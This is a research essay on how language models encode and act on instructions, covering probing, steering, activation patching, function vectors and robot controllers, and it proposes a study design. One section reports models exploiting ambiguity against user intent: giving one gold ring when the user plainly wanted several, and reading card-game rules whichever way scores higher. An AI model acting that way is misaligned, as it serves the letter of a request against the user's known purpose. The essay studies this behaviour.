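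These are large gains from a low base. The average was still close to random guessing, although the models clearly followed the flip on some datasets. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with natural labels.

### Flipped labels in small recent models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that prompting can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size.

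The rate is zero by definition. An answer counts towards it only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ (for example, "positive" and "negative"). Even a model that followed every flip would therefore score zero.

The share of answers that match the flipped label is more useful. After eight examples with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the flipped label on 52.6% of one set of film reviews and 51.6% of another. Without any examples, it had answered about 90% and 92% of these correctly, so the flipped examples had a strong effect but brought the model only to about chance.

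Some of the other models followed the flipped labels more often. The base version of the same Llama model, without instruction tuning, matched the flipped label 62.6% and 58.9% of the time on the two datasets. This agrees with the 2023 finding that instruction tuning makes flips harder to follow, and is evidence against the claim that small models can't follow them at all.

The comparison with 2023 is also uneven because Krishna Kumar used at most eight examples in total, while the 2023 work used 16 per label. The base Llama model's accuracy on the first dataset was still falling quickly at that limit, from 83.4% with two flipped examples to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight.

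The prompts contained a written instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, and the examples with flipped labels contradicted it. A model that stuck to the true labels was obeying the instruction. Failing to follow the flipped labels is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand instructions, and instruction tuning could reasonably make such failures more common.

### Whether a reversal shows a change of strategy

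A model that labels reviews in reverse and one that doesn't could both be weighing the usual meaning of the labels against the evidence of the examples, in slightly different proportions. The odds formula of Tong and colleagues shows how a small difference in weighting could produce opposite labels. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning, and the prompt contains 32 flipped examples. If each example multiplies the odds of the flipped meaning by 1.2, the usual meaning is still favoured by about 3 to 1. If each multiplies them by 1.3, the flipped meaning is favoured by more than 4 to 1. A model that always chooses the likelier label would therefore switch completely when the multiplier rose from 1.2 to 1.3.

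A reversal is still better evidence than a rise in the ordinary score, because a model whose accuracy falls to 22.5% under flipped labels can't be answering from the usual meaning of the labels alone. It must use the pairing of reviews and labels in the prompt. It is unclear whether smaller models also encode that pairing but give it less weight.

The history of Flan-PaLM suggests that something like this can happen. PaLM could partly follow flipped labels, instruction tuning removed the ability, and a few thousand steps of symbol tuning restored it to some extent. It seems unlikely that the model lost the relevant encoding and rebuilt it so quickly on data without flipped labels. A simpler explanation is that training changed how readily the model acted on the examples. But none of these studies examined activations, so this is an inference from behaviour.

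### Requirements that users leave unstated

So far, the right response has followed from the words of the prompt. People also expect an assistant to serve the purpose of a request, which the words may state only in part. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) used 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone to test whether models do this. In one, the user asks the model to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can share a podcast, one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods meets the literal request, but the phone is set to stereo with the balance well to the right, so the two listeners would hear different things at different volumes. To pass, the model has to look up the audio settings, switch to mono, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing.

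Other scenarios involve private information that the user wouldn't want to share, or irreversible actions, such as deleting files without backups. A model passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion.

| Model | Scenarios passed (%) | Average share of criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 67.3 |
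| GPT-5.2 | 33.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek V3p1 | 27.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 | 37.8 |

The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least one of a group of leading models failed it and at least one passed. The best score of 48.3% therefore doesn't mean that the model mishandles half of everyday requests.

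Across the GPT models, the score rose from 18.5 for GPT-4.1 to 44.9 for GPT-5, fell to 20.5 for GPT-5.1 and rose again to 33.7 for GPT-5.2. The margins of error are about six or seven points, so the drop after GPT-5 is too large to be chance. GPT-5.2 is also close to the ceiling on IFEval, so a model can meet nearly all explicit constraints and still miss many unstated ones. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that performance depends more on what training emphasizes than on general capability.

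The scores can't show why a model failed. Suppose it connects the AirPods but leaves the sound in stereo. It may not have inferred that each listener needs both channels, or it may have inferred this but not checked the setting. Some failures may have nothing to do with purpose. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, for example, and a model that interpreted the request correctly could fail because it didn't detect the pause. The researchers examined 156 partial failures and found that models often acted without exploring the phone's settings, configured a feature incompletely or changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. These patterns describe what the models did. To learn whether the models had inferred the user's need, someone would have to ask them separately what it was.

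### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

In the main scenario of *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), the system prompt, which sets a model's role before the user writes anything, told the model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" rings. Giving one ring is a loophole, because someone who asks for some rings almost certainly wants more than one. The researchers also asked the model, in a separate multiple-choice question, whether the user wanted one ring or several.

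Eleven of the fourteen models answered this question correctly every time. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, still gave away only one item in 318 of 480 trials, and it usually gave one whether it had 10 items or 10,000. Gemini-2.0-Flash behaved similarly, while the Qwen models usually gave more than one. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, identified the user's meaning only 34% of the time. It could therefore score low on serving the user's purpose because it failed to infer that purpose, but this would not explain a low score for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

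Calling Llama's behaviour a simple failure would be unfair, since the system prompt gave it a reason to keep the rings. The multiple-choice question also shows only that the model can infer the user's meaning when asked, and it may not have done so while deciding how many rings to give. In its written reasoning for one example, Llama treats "some" as ambiguous and picks the smallest quantity, but Choi and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

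They also tested rules with two readings. In a card game, a player earns 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 otherwise. A black heart with an H earns 10 points if the letter is enough, and 90 if the card must also be a diamond. The researchers then swapped the two scores. A model that always reads the rule the same way would do well in one version and badly in the other, whereas a model that exploits the ambiguity would change its reading to get the higher score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most often, but far from always.

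A similar scenario about tax law can't separate inferring what the government wants from acting on it. The researchers asked whether the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay more or less, and many models answered "less", some on the grounds that high rates can reduce revenue. A model that gives this answer may be treating a lower bill as consistent with the government's wishes.

### Noticing an unreliable speaker

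*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' judgements with their actions in a block-building game. The instructions come from two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who sometimes leave out a colour or a number. If Pia asks for a red stack of three blocks and then a yellow stack, the yellow one should also have three. This natural inference is wrong for eight of Lisa's twelve incomplete instructions. The model sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn which speaker to trust.

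In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. In another, they could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5.

These rules determine the best policy. If the natural inference is right with probability p, relying on it earns an average of 20p − 10 points. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. Since p is 1 for Pia and one third for Lisa, someone who already knew both speakers would never question Pia and would always question Lisa about her incomplete instructions.

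| | Drop in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |
| Best policy | | 0 | 12 | |

The models' confidence dropped only when Lisa's instructions were incomplete, so they had not simply treated her as a bad speaker. GPT-5.1 distinguished the two speakers best but did not use the distinction when it could ask questions. Gemini questioned both about almost everything, which was right for Lisa but wasted nearly 60 points with Pia. Claude's ratings barely differed between the speakers, so it may have treated them similarly because it did not detect the difference.

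People did somewhat better in this respect. Half of the participants asked at least one question, and this group asked questions in 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered them. The comparison is rough, because participants lost no points for asking and the figures exclude those who never asked.

The ratings and the questions also come from separate sessions. Being asked for a confidence rating after every structure may have led GPT-5.1 to track Lisa's mistakes more closely than it did when nobody asked. Even so, its ratings show that it could detect the problem with the weights it had. A later version that made the same judgments and asked Lisa about all twelve incomplete instructions would understand her no better, but it would earn about 100 points more than if it relied on the natural inference each time.

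## How models represent instructions internally

GPT-5.1's confidence ratings for Lisa's instructions suggest that a model can register a problem without acting on it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can look in its hidden activations for signs of problems it registers but doesn't act on. They can also compare checkpoints to see whether training added information about an instruction or changed what the model does with it.

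Internal evidence that a representation has changed must meet three conditions. First, the model must encode the instruction consistently across different wordings, since otherwise it may have encoded only particular words. Second, altering the encoding must change the output. Third, the encoding must differ between the earlier and later checkpoints. If it doesn't, benchmark gains more likely come from better use of the same encoding.

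### Why a successful probe is not enough

The most common type of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Each token has thousands of activations, so a linear probe trained on 120 prompts can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on prompts it wasn't trained on.

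Even on new prompts, a probe can succeed by picking up on vocabulary. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, deliberately built this flaw into one test about people who share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. When each intent had its own distinctive wording, a probe identified the intent perfectly at every layer, even an early one where we would expect little beyond the words themselves.

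In the main test, Kwon removed this clue. Both messages in each pair ended the same way, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening clause set the intent, either by saying that the sender was proud of the object or by asking for blunt criticism. The messages covered 60 objects and used eight phrasings of each intent. Kwon trained the probe on seven phrasings and tested it on the eighth, using the activations just before the model's reply.

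In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48, which is chance. The requests for criticism were more explicit than the other messages, so Kwon ran a version in which both senders made an explicit request. The probe still scored at least 0.90 on four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts. When senders only implied what they wanted, for example by mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio, the probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 on six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts.

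These controls are good evidence that the models encode the intent across different wordings. The probe also scored 0.99 on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the encoding was there before instruction tuning. Someone who tested only the tuned models could easily have attributed it to the tuning.

The probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to behaviour. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback. The probe had perfect accuracy on the matched messages for all six tuned models, but the models' replies differed widely.

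| Model | Probe accuracy | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.00 | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.00 | 93% | 96% |

### What steering adds

The last column of the table comes from activation steering, an intervention that adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes. Kwon used the probe's own weights as the direction:

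$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is the probe's weights, n̄ is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α is the dose. In Qwen2.5-3B, a dose of 0.5 raised the share of wishes the model honoured from 65% to 82%, and a dose of 1 raised it to 98%. At a dose of 1.5, its replies stopped making sense.

Kwon pushed the activations towards "recognition" on messages whose senders wanted recognition, so the intervention supplied the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model already had the right intent and only needed help to use it. When Kwon applied the same push to messages from people who had asked for criticism, the share who got any fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. A model that made better use of its own encoding would have treated the two groups differently.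 When Kwon instead prompted Qwen2.5-3B to consider what the person was looking for, which left it to rely on its own encoding, the share of wishes it honoured fell to 45%.

Still, the steering result shows that activations near the encoded intent can control the reply. Kwon steered the model on 24 messages, both towards criticism and in the opposite direction, and counted how many more replies offered feedback when steered towards criticism. The difference was 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of direction mattered, but only narrowly, since the best of 48 random directions of the same size produced differences of 13 and 15.

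In a second pair of intents, senders described a difficulty either to get support or to get help solving it. The probe identified the intent with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts. But in the two models for which Kwon reports the comparison, steering along random directions changed the replies as much as steering along the probe's direction. The activations therefore contained information about the intent, but this test gave no evidence that the models used it.

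Failed steering also doesn't prove that the information is unused, because adding one vector may be too crude a change. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two different prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They then looked for one formula that would turn the activations under the first prompt into those under the second. The simplest formula, x + b, adds the same vector b to the activations x in every case. A more flexible one, xM + b, can also mix the activations through a matrix M.

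Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activations at one layer with the converted ones and checked whether the model then answered the second prompt. Adding a vector helped, but only the more flexible formula came close to reproducing how the second prompt groups the texts, and it also improved the answers. An instruction therefore seems to change a model's activations in ways that adding a steering vector can't fully reproduce.

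Kwon's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Most messages came from templates, and only 23 were written individually. Kwon scored roughly the first 40 tokens of each reply, and in Qwen2.5-3B the effect faded over replies of 100 tokens. For four of the six models, Kwon chose the steering layer using the same messages used to measure its success, although the effect held up on separate messages in the two models Kwon checked. Most importantly for comparing checkpoints, Kwon probed the base models but did not steer them, so we don't know whether the encoded intent could affect their output.

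### Instruction vectors before and after tuning

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, intervened on both base and tuned models. They tested the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training: the base model, the model after supervised instruction tuning and the model after preference training.

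Their main tasks came in contrasting pairs, in which the same query needs a different answer under each instruction. Given the adjective "cold", for instance, the model had to state its comparative form in one task ("colder") and its antonym in the other ("hot"). A second pair asked for an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. They also used four tasks from BIG-Bench. To find where the model stores the instruction, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another:

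1. Run the full prompt, with the instruction before the query, and save the activations at the instruction's last token, which is a full stop or colon.
2. Run the query with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the filler's activations at one or more layers with the saved ones.
4. Check how far the right answer rises in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

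In the third step, the model received the instruction only through the copied activations. The right answer still rose in the ranking, so the activations of one punctuation mark carried a usable summary of the task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this summary an instruction vector. It forms before the model processes the query.

Copying two layers together often helped far more than copying either alone. On the question of whether an animal can fly, copying layers 3 and 7 together had a strong effect, although copying either one alone had little. Across all models and tasks, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

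Part of this could come from the scoring. The main measure was the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, so moving from 100th to 20th place adds 0.04, while moving from 20th to first adds 0.95. Two equally strong patches would therefore look much more effective together than apart. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's raw score for the answer, which doesn't have this problem. A researcher who patches one layer at a time could therefore miss an encoding that an early checkpoint already has and wrongly conclude that later training created it.

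All three checkpoints had instruction vectors whose layers worked together in this way. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also used a language model to help write 200 rewordings of each contrasting instruction, then trained a linear probe to tell the tasks apart, which it did with over 98% accuracy for both base and tuned models. The probe result is weaker evidence than Kwon's because rewordings of "state its antonym" are likely to share words such as "antonym" or "opposite". The patching results partly make up for this, since they show that the activations affect the answer.

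Tuning changed which layers were most effective and spread the effect over more layers. In the seven-billion-parameter models, copied activations also helped more after tuning. In the smaller models, the differences between checkpoints were less consistent.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues think the larger change comes after the instruction vector has formed. They traced how information flows from the instruction's last token to the answer and recorded which attention heads took part. In the first layers, nearly the same heads were active for every instruction, but in later layers the heads differed from task to task. They conclude that the vector selects which later circuit handles the query, and that a base model can form the vector but needs instruction tuning before the vector can select a circuit.

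The second half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The tracing involved no interventions and covered only the one-billion-parameter models. The main evidence for a difference between checkpoints is which layers mattered. On the antonym task, for example, the best combinations of three layers mostly included one of the last two layers in the tuned models and the first two in the base model. This is compatible with tuning having introduced the selection, but testing that directly would require changing the vector in both models and checking whether only the tuned one switches circuits.

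### Instructions compared with worked examples

If a model had one general encoding of each task, instructions and worked examples should both lead to it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

They first recorded each attention head's average output on prompts that the model answered correctly. Then they gave the model an uninformative prompt, replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Adding up the averages of the 20 most helpful heads gives a function vector:

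$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}_t$$

where A is the set of 20 heads and $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head a on task t. When they added a function vector derived from instructions to a run without any instruction, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

The models mostly used different heads for examples and instructions. The two sets of 20 heads shared seven in the three-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the eight-billion-parameter ones. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two ways of presenting a task use different but partly overlapping mechanisms, though they acknowledge that other methods might still find a common encoding. Adding both vectors worked better than adding either one, although in some cases adding the same vector twice did about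 as well.

This is evidence against one kind of change in representation, in which training gives the model a single encoding of the task however the user conveys it. It doesn't rule out a general encoding that covers only instructions. It also helps explain the earlier findings about flipped labels, since instruction tuning could strengthen one route to a task while leaving the other largely unchanged.

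Davidson and colleagues also found that function vectors from instructions worked much better in tuned models than in base models. In OLMo-2, the vectors improved after supervised tuning and again after preference training, but hardly changed in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers then added vectors from the tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the vectors produced in the tuned models. In the smaller Llama-3.2 models, the added vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

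These results seem at first to disagree with those of Bigoulaeva and colleagues about which part of the model tuning changes. If a base model can act on a vector from its tuned version, then its later processing already works and it lacked a good vector. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that the base model already had the vector but its later processing needed tuning.

The two studies took activations from different points in the prompt, which may explain the difference. Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied them from the end of the instruction, while Davidson and colleagues took them from the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer. A base model could form a summary of the instruction at its final full stop and be able to carry out the task, yet fail to transfer that summary to the position where it produces the answer. Tuning would then improve this transfer. Neither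 study tested this directly. A transplanted vector also contains results the tuned model computed, just as the attention patterns inserted into earlier Pythia checkpoints contained results computed by later ones.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training introduces "an alternative task inference mechanism". Their evidence is that the heads for worked examples changed little, while those for instructions moved to earlier layers. If they are right, tuned models have a new way of working out the task from an instruction, so better use is only part of the explanation.

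### Rewired or reweighted circuits

Tuning could change a model's behaviour by making it use new attention heads or by changing the influence of the existing ones. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) set criteria for both outcomes in advance and compared base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned. For example, a prompt might state that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then end with "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" for the model to complete.

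Tuned models repeated the false statement much less often. To find the attention heads responsible, Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by their influence on the choice between the false answer and the true one, then suppressed the five that pushed the model most towards the prompt's false answer. The approximate results are below.

| | Base model follows the false statement | With five heads suppressed | Tuned model follows the false statement | With five heads suppressed |
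|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% | 24% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | 4% | 37% | 3% |

The drop is smaller in the tuned models because their starting rates were lower. As a share of the starting rate, the drops are similar: 46% and 38% for Llama, 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network made almost no difference on average.

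Eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning, and only two or three heads in each family switched between favouring the prompt and favouring the stored fact. The connections between components changed more. Of the 50 most important, 38 were the same in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweighted an existing circuit rather than building a new one.

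The conclusion is convincing for these prompts. It shows that behaviour can shift by 40 to 50 points while a model still relies on most of the same heads. But the prompts contained no instructions, and the researchers gave them to the tuned models without their usual chat format. Finding the same heads also doesn't prove that they carry the same information, since tuning can change what a head computes without changing its importance.

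The behavioural shift was also narrow. When a short, coherent passage presented the same falsehood with supporting details, tuned models accepted it at least 88% of the time, close to the rate for base models. Someone who tested only the bare statement might have thought tuned models had a new, general way of weighing prompts against memory.

### Robots that ignore a changed instruction

The most complete comparison of an earlier and a later model comes from robotics. Many robot controllers take a written instruction and a camera image, but they can score very well while ignoring the instruction because each scene in training usually came with only one task. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) also argues mathematically that once the arm starts moving towards an object, the images reveal the task, so training no longer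 rewards the controller for reading the instruction.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tests controllers in familiar scenes with instructions that name a different object. The controllers completed the original task 69.5% to 95.3% of the time and the new one at most 11.5% of the time.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens in world action models, which predict both a robot's movements and the video that should result. One such model, OpenWAM, succeeded on 94.0% of its original tasks. When the researchers changed the goal but kept the scene, the model achieved the new goal in 5.1% of trials and the old one in 80.9%.

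Ji and colleagues suspected that the instruction was competing with a habit. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the model habitually picks up B. In their account, the activations for each object contain its appearance, v. The object named in the instruction also gets an instruction component I, and the habitual object gets a habit component P. The difference between the activations for A and those for B is then

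$$\Delta_A = (v_A + I) - (v_B + P) = U + I$$

when the instruction names A, and

$$\Delta_B = v_A - (v_B + P + I) = U - I$$

when it names B, where U = v_A − v_B − P. Half the difference between the two lines is I, so the researchers could isolate the instruction component by changing only the instruction.

They then amplified I in the activations for the named object. On tasks that involved picking up an object, OpenWAM's success rose from 3.8% to 53.0% without any change to its weights. Moving the habit component to the named object resulted in 50.8% success. This is strong evidence that both components influence the robot's choice. But the researchers had to know which object was correct to amplify the signal there, so the intervention gave the model some help beyond strengthening its own signal.

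In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model further with linear classifiers attached to its intermediate activations. The classifiers had to mark the object or destination named in the instruction, and the researchers used their errors to update both the classifiers and the model's weights. They removed the classifiers after training. The model saw no demonstrations of how to carry out the new instructions.

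| Model | New goals before | New goals after | Original tasks before | Original tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

A benchmark of the original tasks would have missed this change entirely, and for OpenWAM it would have recorded a slight decline.

Ji and colleagues measured the components before and after training. At one layer of OpenWAM, the average instruction component grew from 3.4 to 14.1, while U shrank from 26.1 to 22.9. The instruction component kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions. Training therefore seems to have strengthened an encoding the model already had, as the better-use explanation would predict.

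The algebra also explains why a rise in probe accuracy can be misleading. To identify the named object under both instructions, a linear probe with weights w needs w·I to be larger than the absolute value of w·U. If I is small and U varies from scene to scene, the probe may do little better than chance even though the model encodes the instruction. In a related comparison, probe accuracy averaged 51.5% across the layers of a model that ignored instructions, and 77.5% after the model had trained on demonstrations with contrasting instructions. From these numbers alone, a reader could reasonably, but perhaps wrongly, conclude that training had created the information.

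Wider coverage probably also contributed to OpenWAM's gain, since the extra training marked the right object for most of the changed instructions in the test. But coverage of particular scenes can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenWAM still achieved 49.6% of the new goals in scenes left out of that training.

### How far the evidence favours better use

In each of these comparisons, the earlier model already had much of what the later one relied on. Gains from post-training therefore more plausibly come from better use of existing representations than from a completely new encoding.

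The evidence is much less informative about gains from pretraining. Pretraining text contains many instructions, so any major change in how a model represents them may have happened before the earliest checkpoint in these studies. If the scores of 60, 68 and 76 came from models with longer pretraining or more parameters, comparing base and tuned versions would not explain the rise.

The probes also had little room to detect improvement, because a probe that is 98% or 99% accurate on a base model can't get much better after tuning, even if the tuned model encodes more kinds of instruction. This matters because the test instructions were simple. Telling "comparative" from "antonym" is much easier than keeping track of a word limit, two forbidden words and a required closing phrase throughout a long answer. A base model might encode the first kind of instruction perfectly and the second kind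 hardly at all.

Whether an improvement counts as better use also depends on what we call a representation. Yetman requires, among other conditions, that the internal state help cause behaviour. If a base model's activations contained information about an instruction but could not affect the model's output, the model would not yet represent the instruction in his sense, and training that let the information affect the output would create a representation. Patching showed that OLMo-2's instruction vectors could already affect the answer in the base model, so they meet this condition. The intent that Kwon found in base models may not meet it, since nobody steered those models to test whether the intent affects their output.

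### What small models can say about frontier ones

These experiments used small language models, most with eight billion parameters or fewer. The largest, which Kwon probed but did not steer, had 32 billion. None of the studies examined a frontier model, and outside researchers can't access the activations of closed models.

Some findings already vary between models within this size range. The effect of tuning on OLMo-2's instruction vectors was clearer at seven billion parameters than at one billion. In Kwon's experiments, a large gap between the encoded intent and the reply appeared in three of the five models with eight billion parameters or fewer, but not at 14 or 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model still encoded the intent, with a probe accuracy of 0.99, and honoured a wish for recognition 78% of the time. Larger models are therefore more likely to share the encoding than the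 failure to use it. Size may not be the reason for the difference, though, because so few models were tested and Mistral-7B did better than Qwen2.5-14B.

Small models are more useful for testing whether an inference is sound. OpenWAM failed on new goals while carrying a signal that could direct it to the right object. This is a counterexample to the first step of a common argument, which holds that a model that fails to follow an instruction must not have understood it, and that a later model that succeeds must have learned to. A frontier model's failures could have a different cause, but its developers would need to examine its activations to rule out the same one.

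## A study that would tell the three explanations apart

Each test described so far leaves at least two explanations possible. Researchers could narrow the choice by running all the tests on the same checkpoints and recording their predictions beforehand.

### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows the results to expect if it accounts for most of the rise in score between an earlier and a later checkpoint. D is the drop in score when researchers alter the instruction but still grade against the original answers. An asterisk marks a result that at least one other explanation can also predict.

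| Measurement | Wider coverage | Better use | Changed representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate curve | Rises, smoothly or in steps* | Rises, smoothly or in steps* | Rises, smoothly or in steps* |
| Unfamiliar constraint types | Little or no gain* | Gain on types the earlier checkpoint already encoded* | Gain throughout the domain of the new encoding* |
| Altered instructions | D rises on familiar constraints* | D rises on constraints already encoded* | D rises on familiar and unfamiliar constraints* |
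| Agreement across cousin prompts | Rises where the wording resembles training data* | Rises* | Rises* |
| Internal change between checkpoints | More encodings, each serving a narrow set of prompts | The earlier encoding, with more effect on the output | A new shared encoding that improves unfamiliar cases when the earlier checkpoint acquires it |

Even finding little or no gain on unfamiliar types would not rule out the better-use explanation, which predicts the same result if the earlier checkpoint had encoded only familiar types.

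Some invented probabilities show how little we can learn from the aggregate curve. Suppose we start by giving each explanation a one-in-three chance of being the main cause. We expect a smooth rise 90% of the time under wider coverage, 90% under better use and 70% under changed representation, since some new encodings would cause a visible jump. After a smooth rise, the chances are 36%, 36% and 28%. Suppose instead that we see a clear gain on unfamiliar types, which we expect 10% of the time under wider coverage, 50% under better use and 80% under changed representation. The chances become 7%, 36% and 57%. Wider coverage is now unlikely to be the main cause, but we still need internal evidence to choose between the other two.

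### Measuring the internal change

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers to the same questions, before and after post-training. One task was to judge whether statements, including some with a negation, were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers until post-training repaired them. When Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints, the representation of the statement itself contributed to the repair in the earlier layers, strongly in one of the four models traced. A probe that already scores near its maximum can miss such a change in representation, which makes the repair look like better use alone.

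Yang and Park (2026) ran a more direct test in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning problem used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test problems mixed the two groups.

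Yang and Park took two models that did badly on mixed problems and trained them further on ordinary pretraining text, while pulling their activations at one layer towards those of a successful model. They kept pulling the activations closer during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed problems rose to 0.28 for one model and 0.27 for the other. When they instead trained the weak models to imitate the successful model's outputs, accuracy stayed at 0.07.

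The same training procedure could transfer a later checkpoint's representation to an earlier one. Unlike copying activations on a test prompt, it would not also transfer the later model's solution to that prompt.

### The design

The study would have five parts:

1. Take one model family with known training data and several pretraining seeds. Give every copy the same post-training, with some constraint types left out.
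2. Save checkpoints at close intervals through pretraining and post-training.
3. Write a fixed set of items at increasing distances from the training data: familiar prompts, cousin prompts, familiar constraints with numbers outside the training range, withheld constraint types and randomly generated rules.
4. Publish the predictions, the main comparison and the rules for excluding failed runs before testing begins.
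5. Run all five measurements on every checkpoint.

An exclusion rule must not depend on the result of interest. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable rule, which is to drop a Pythia run if its loss on recent text is too far above the median for the suite.

The study also needs controls. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares two samples of replies from the same model, which should show no difference, and then tests models changed by known amounts. In this study, one control could train a model on additional familiar examples alone, to show how wider coverage affects all five measurements. Another could strengthen an existing instruction signal, as Ji and colleagues did in OpenWAM. A changed representation is harder to produce deliberately, though Yang and Park came close by giving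 models the cities' true coordinates throughout training. Accuracy on mixed problems was 0.90 with the true coordinates and 0.17 with shuffled ones.

### Which models could be used

Several suites of open models include pretraining runs repeated with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides the small multi-seed Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 known text collections and 14 model sizes up to one billion parameters, with three seeds even for its largest runs and more than 30,000 checkpoints. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the largest run in Delphi, a suite from the open-model project Marin, has 25 billion parameters, and the suite includes several seeds for its larger runs and checkpoints from during training.

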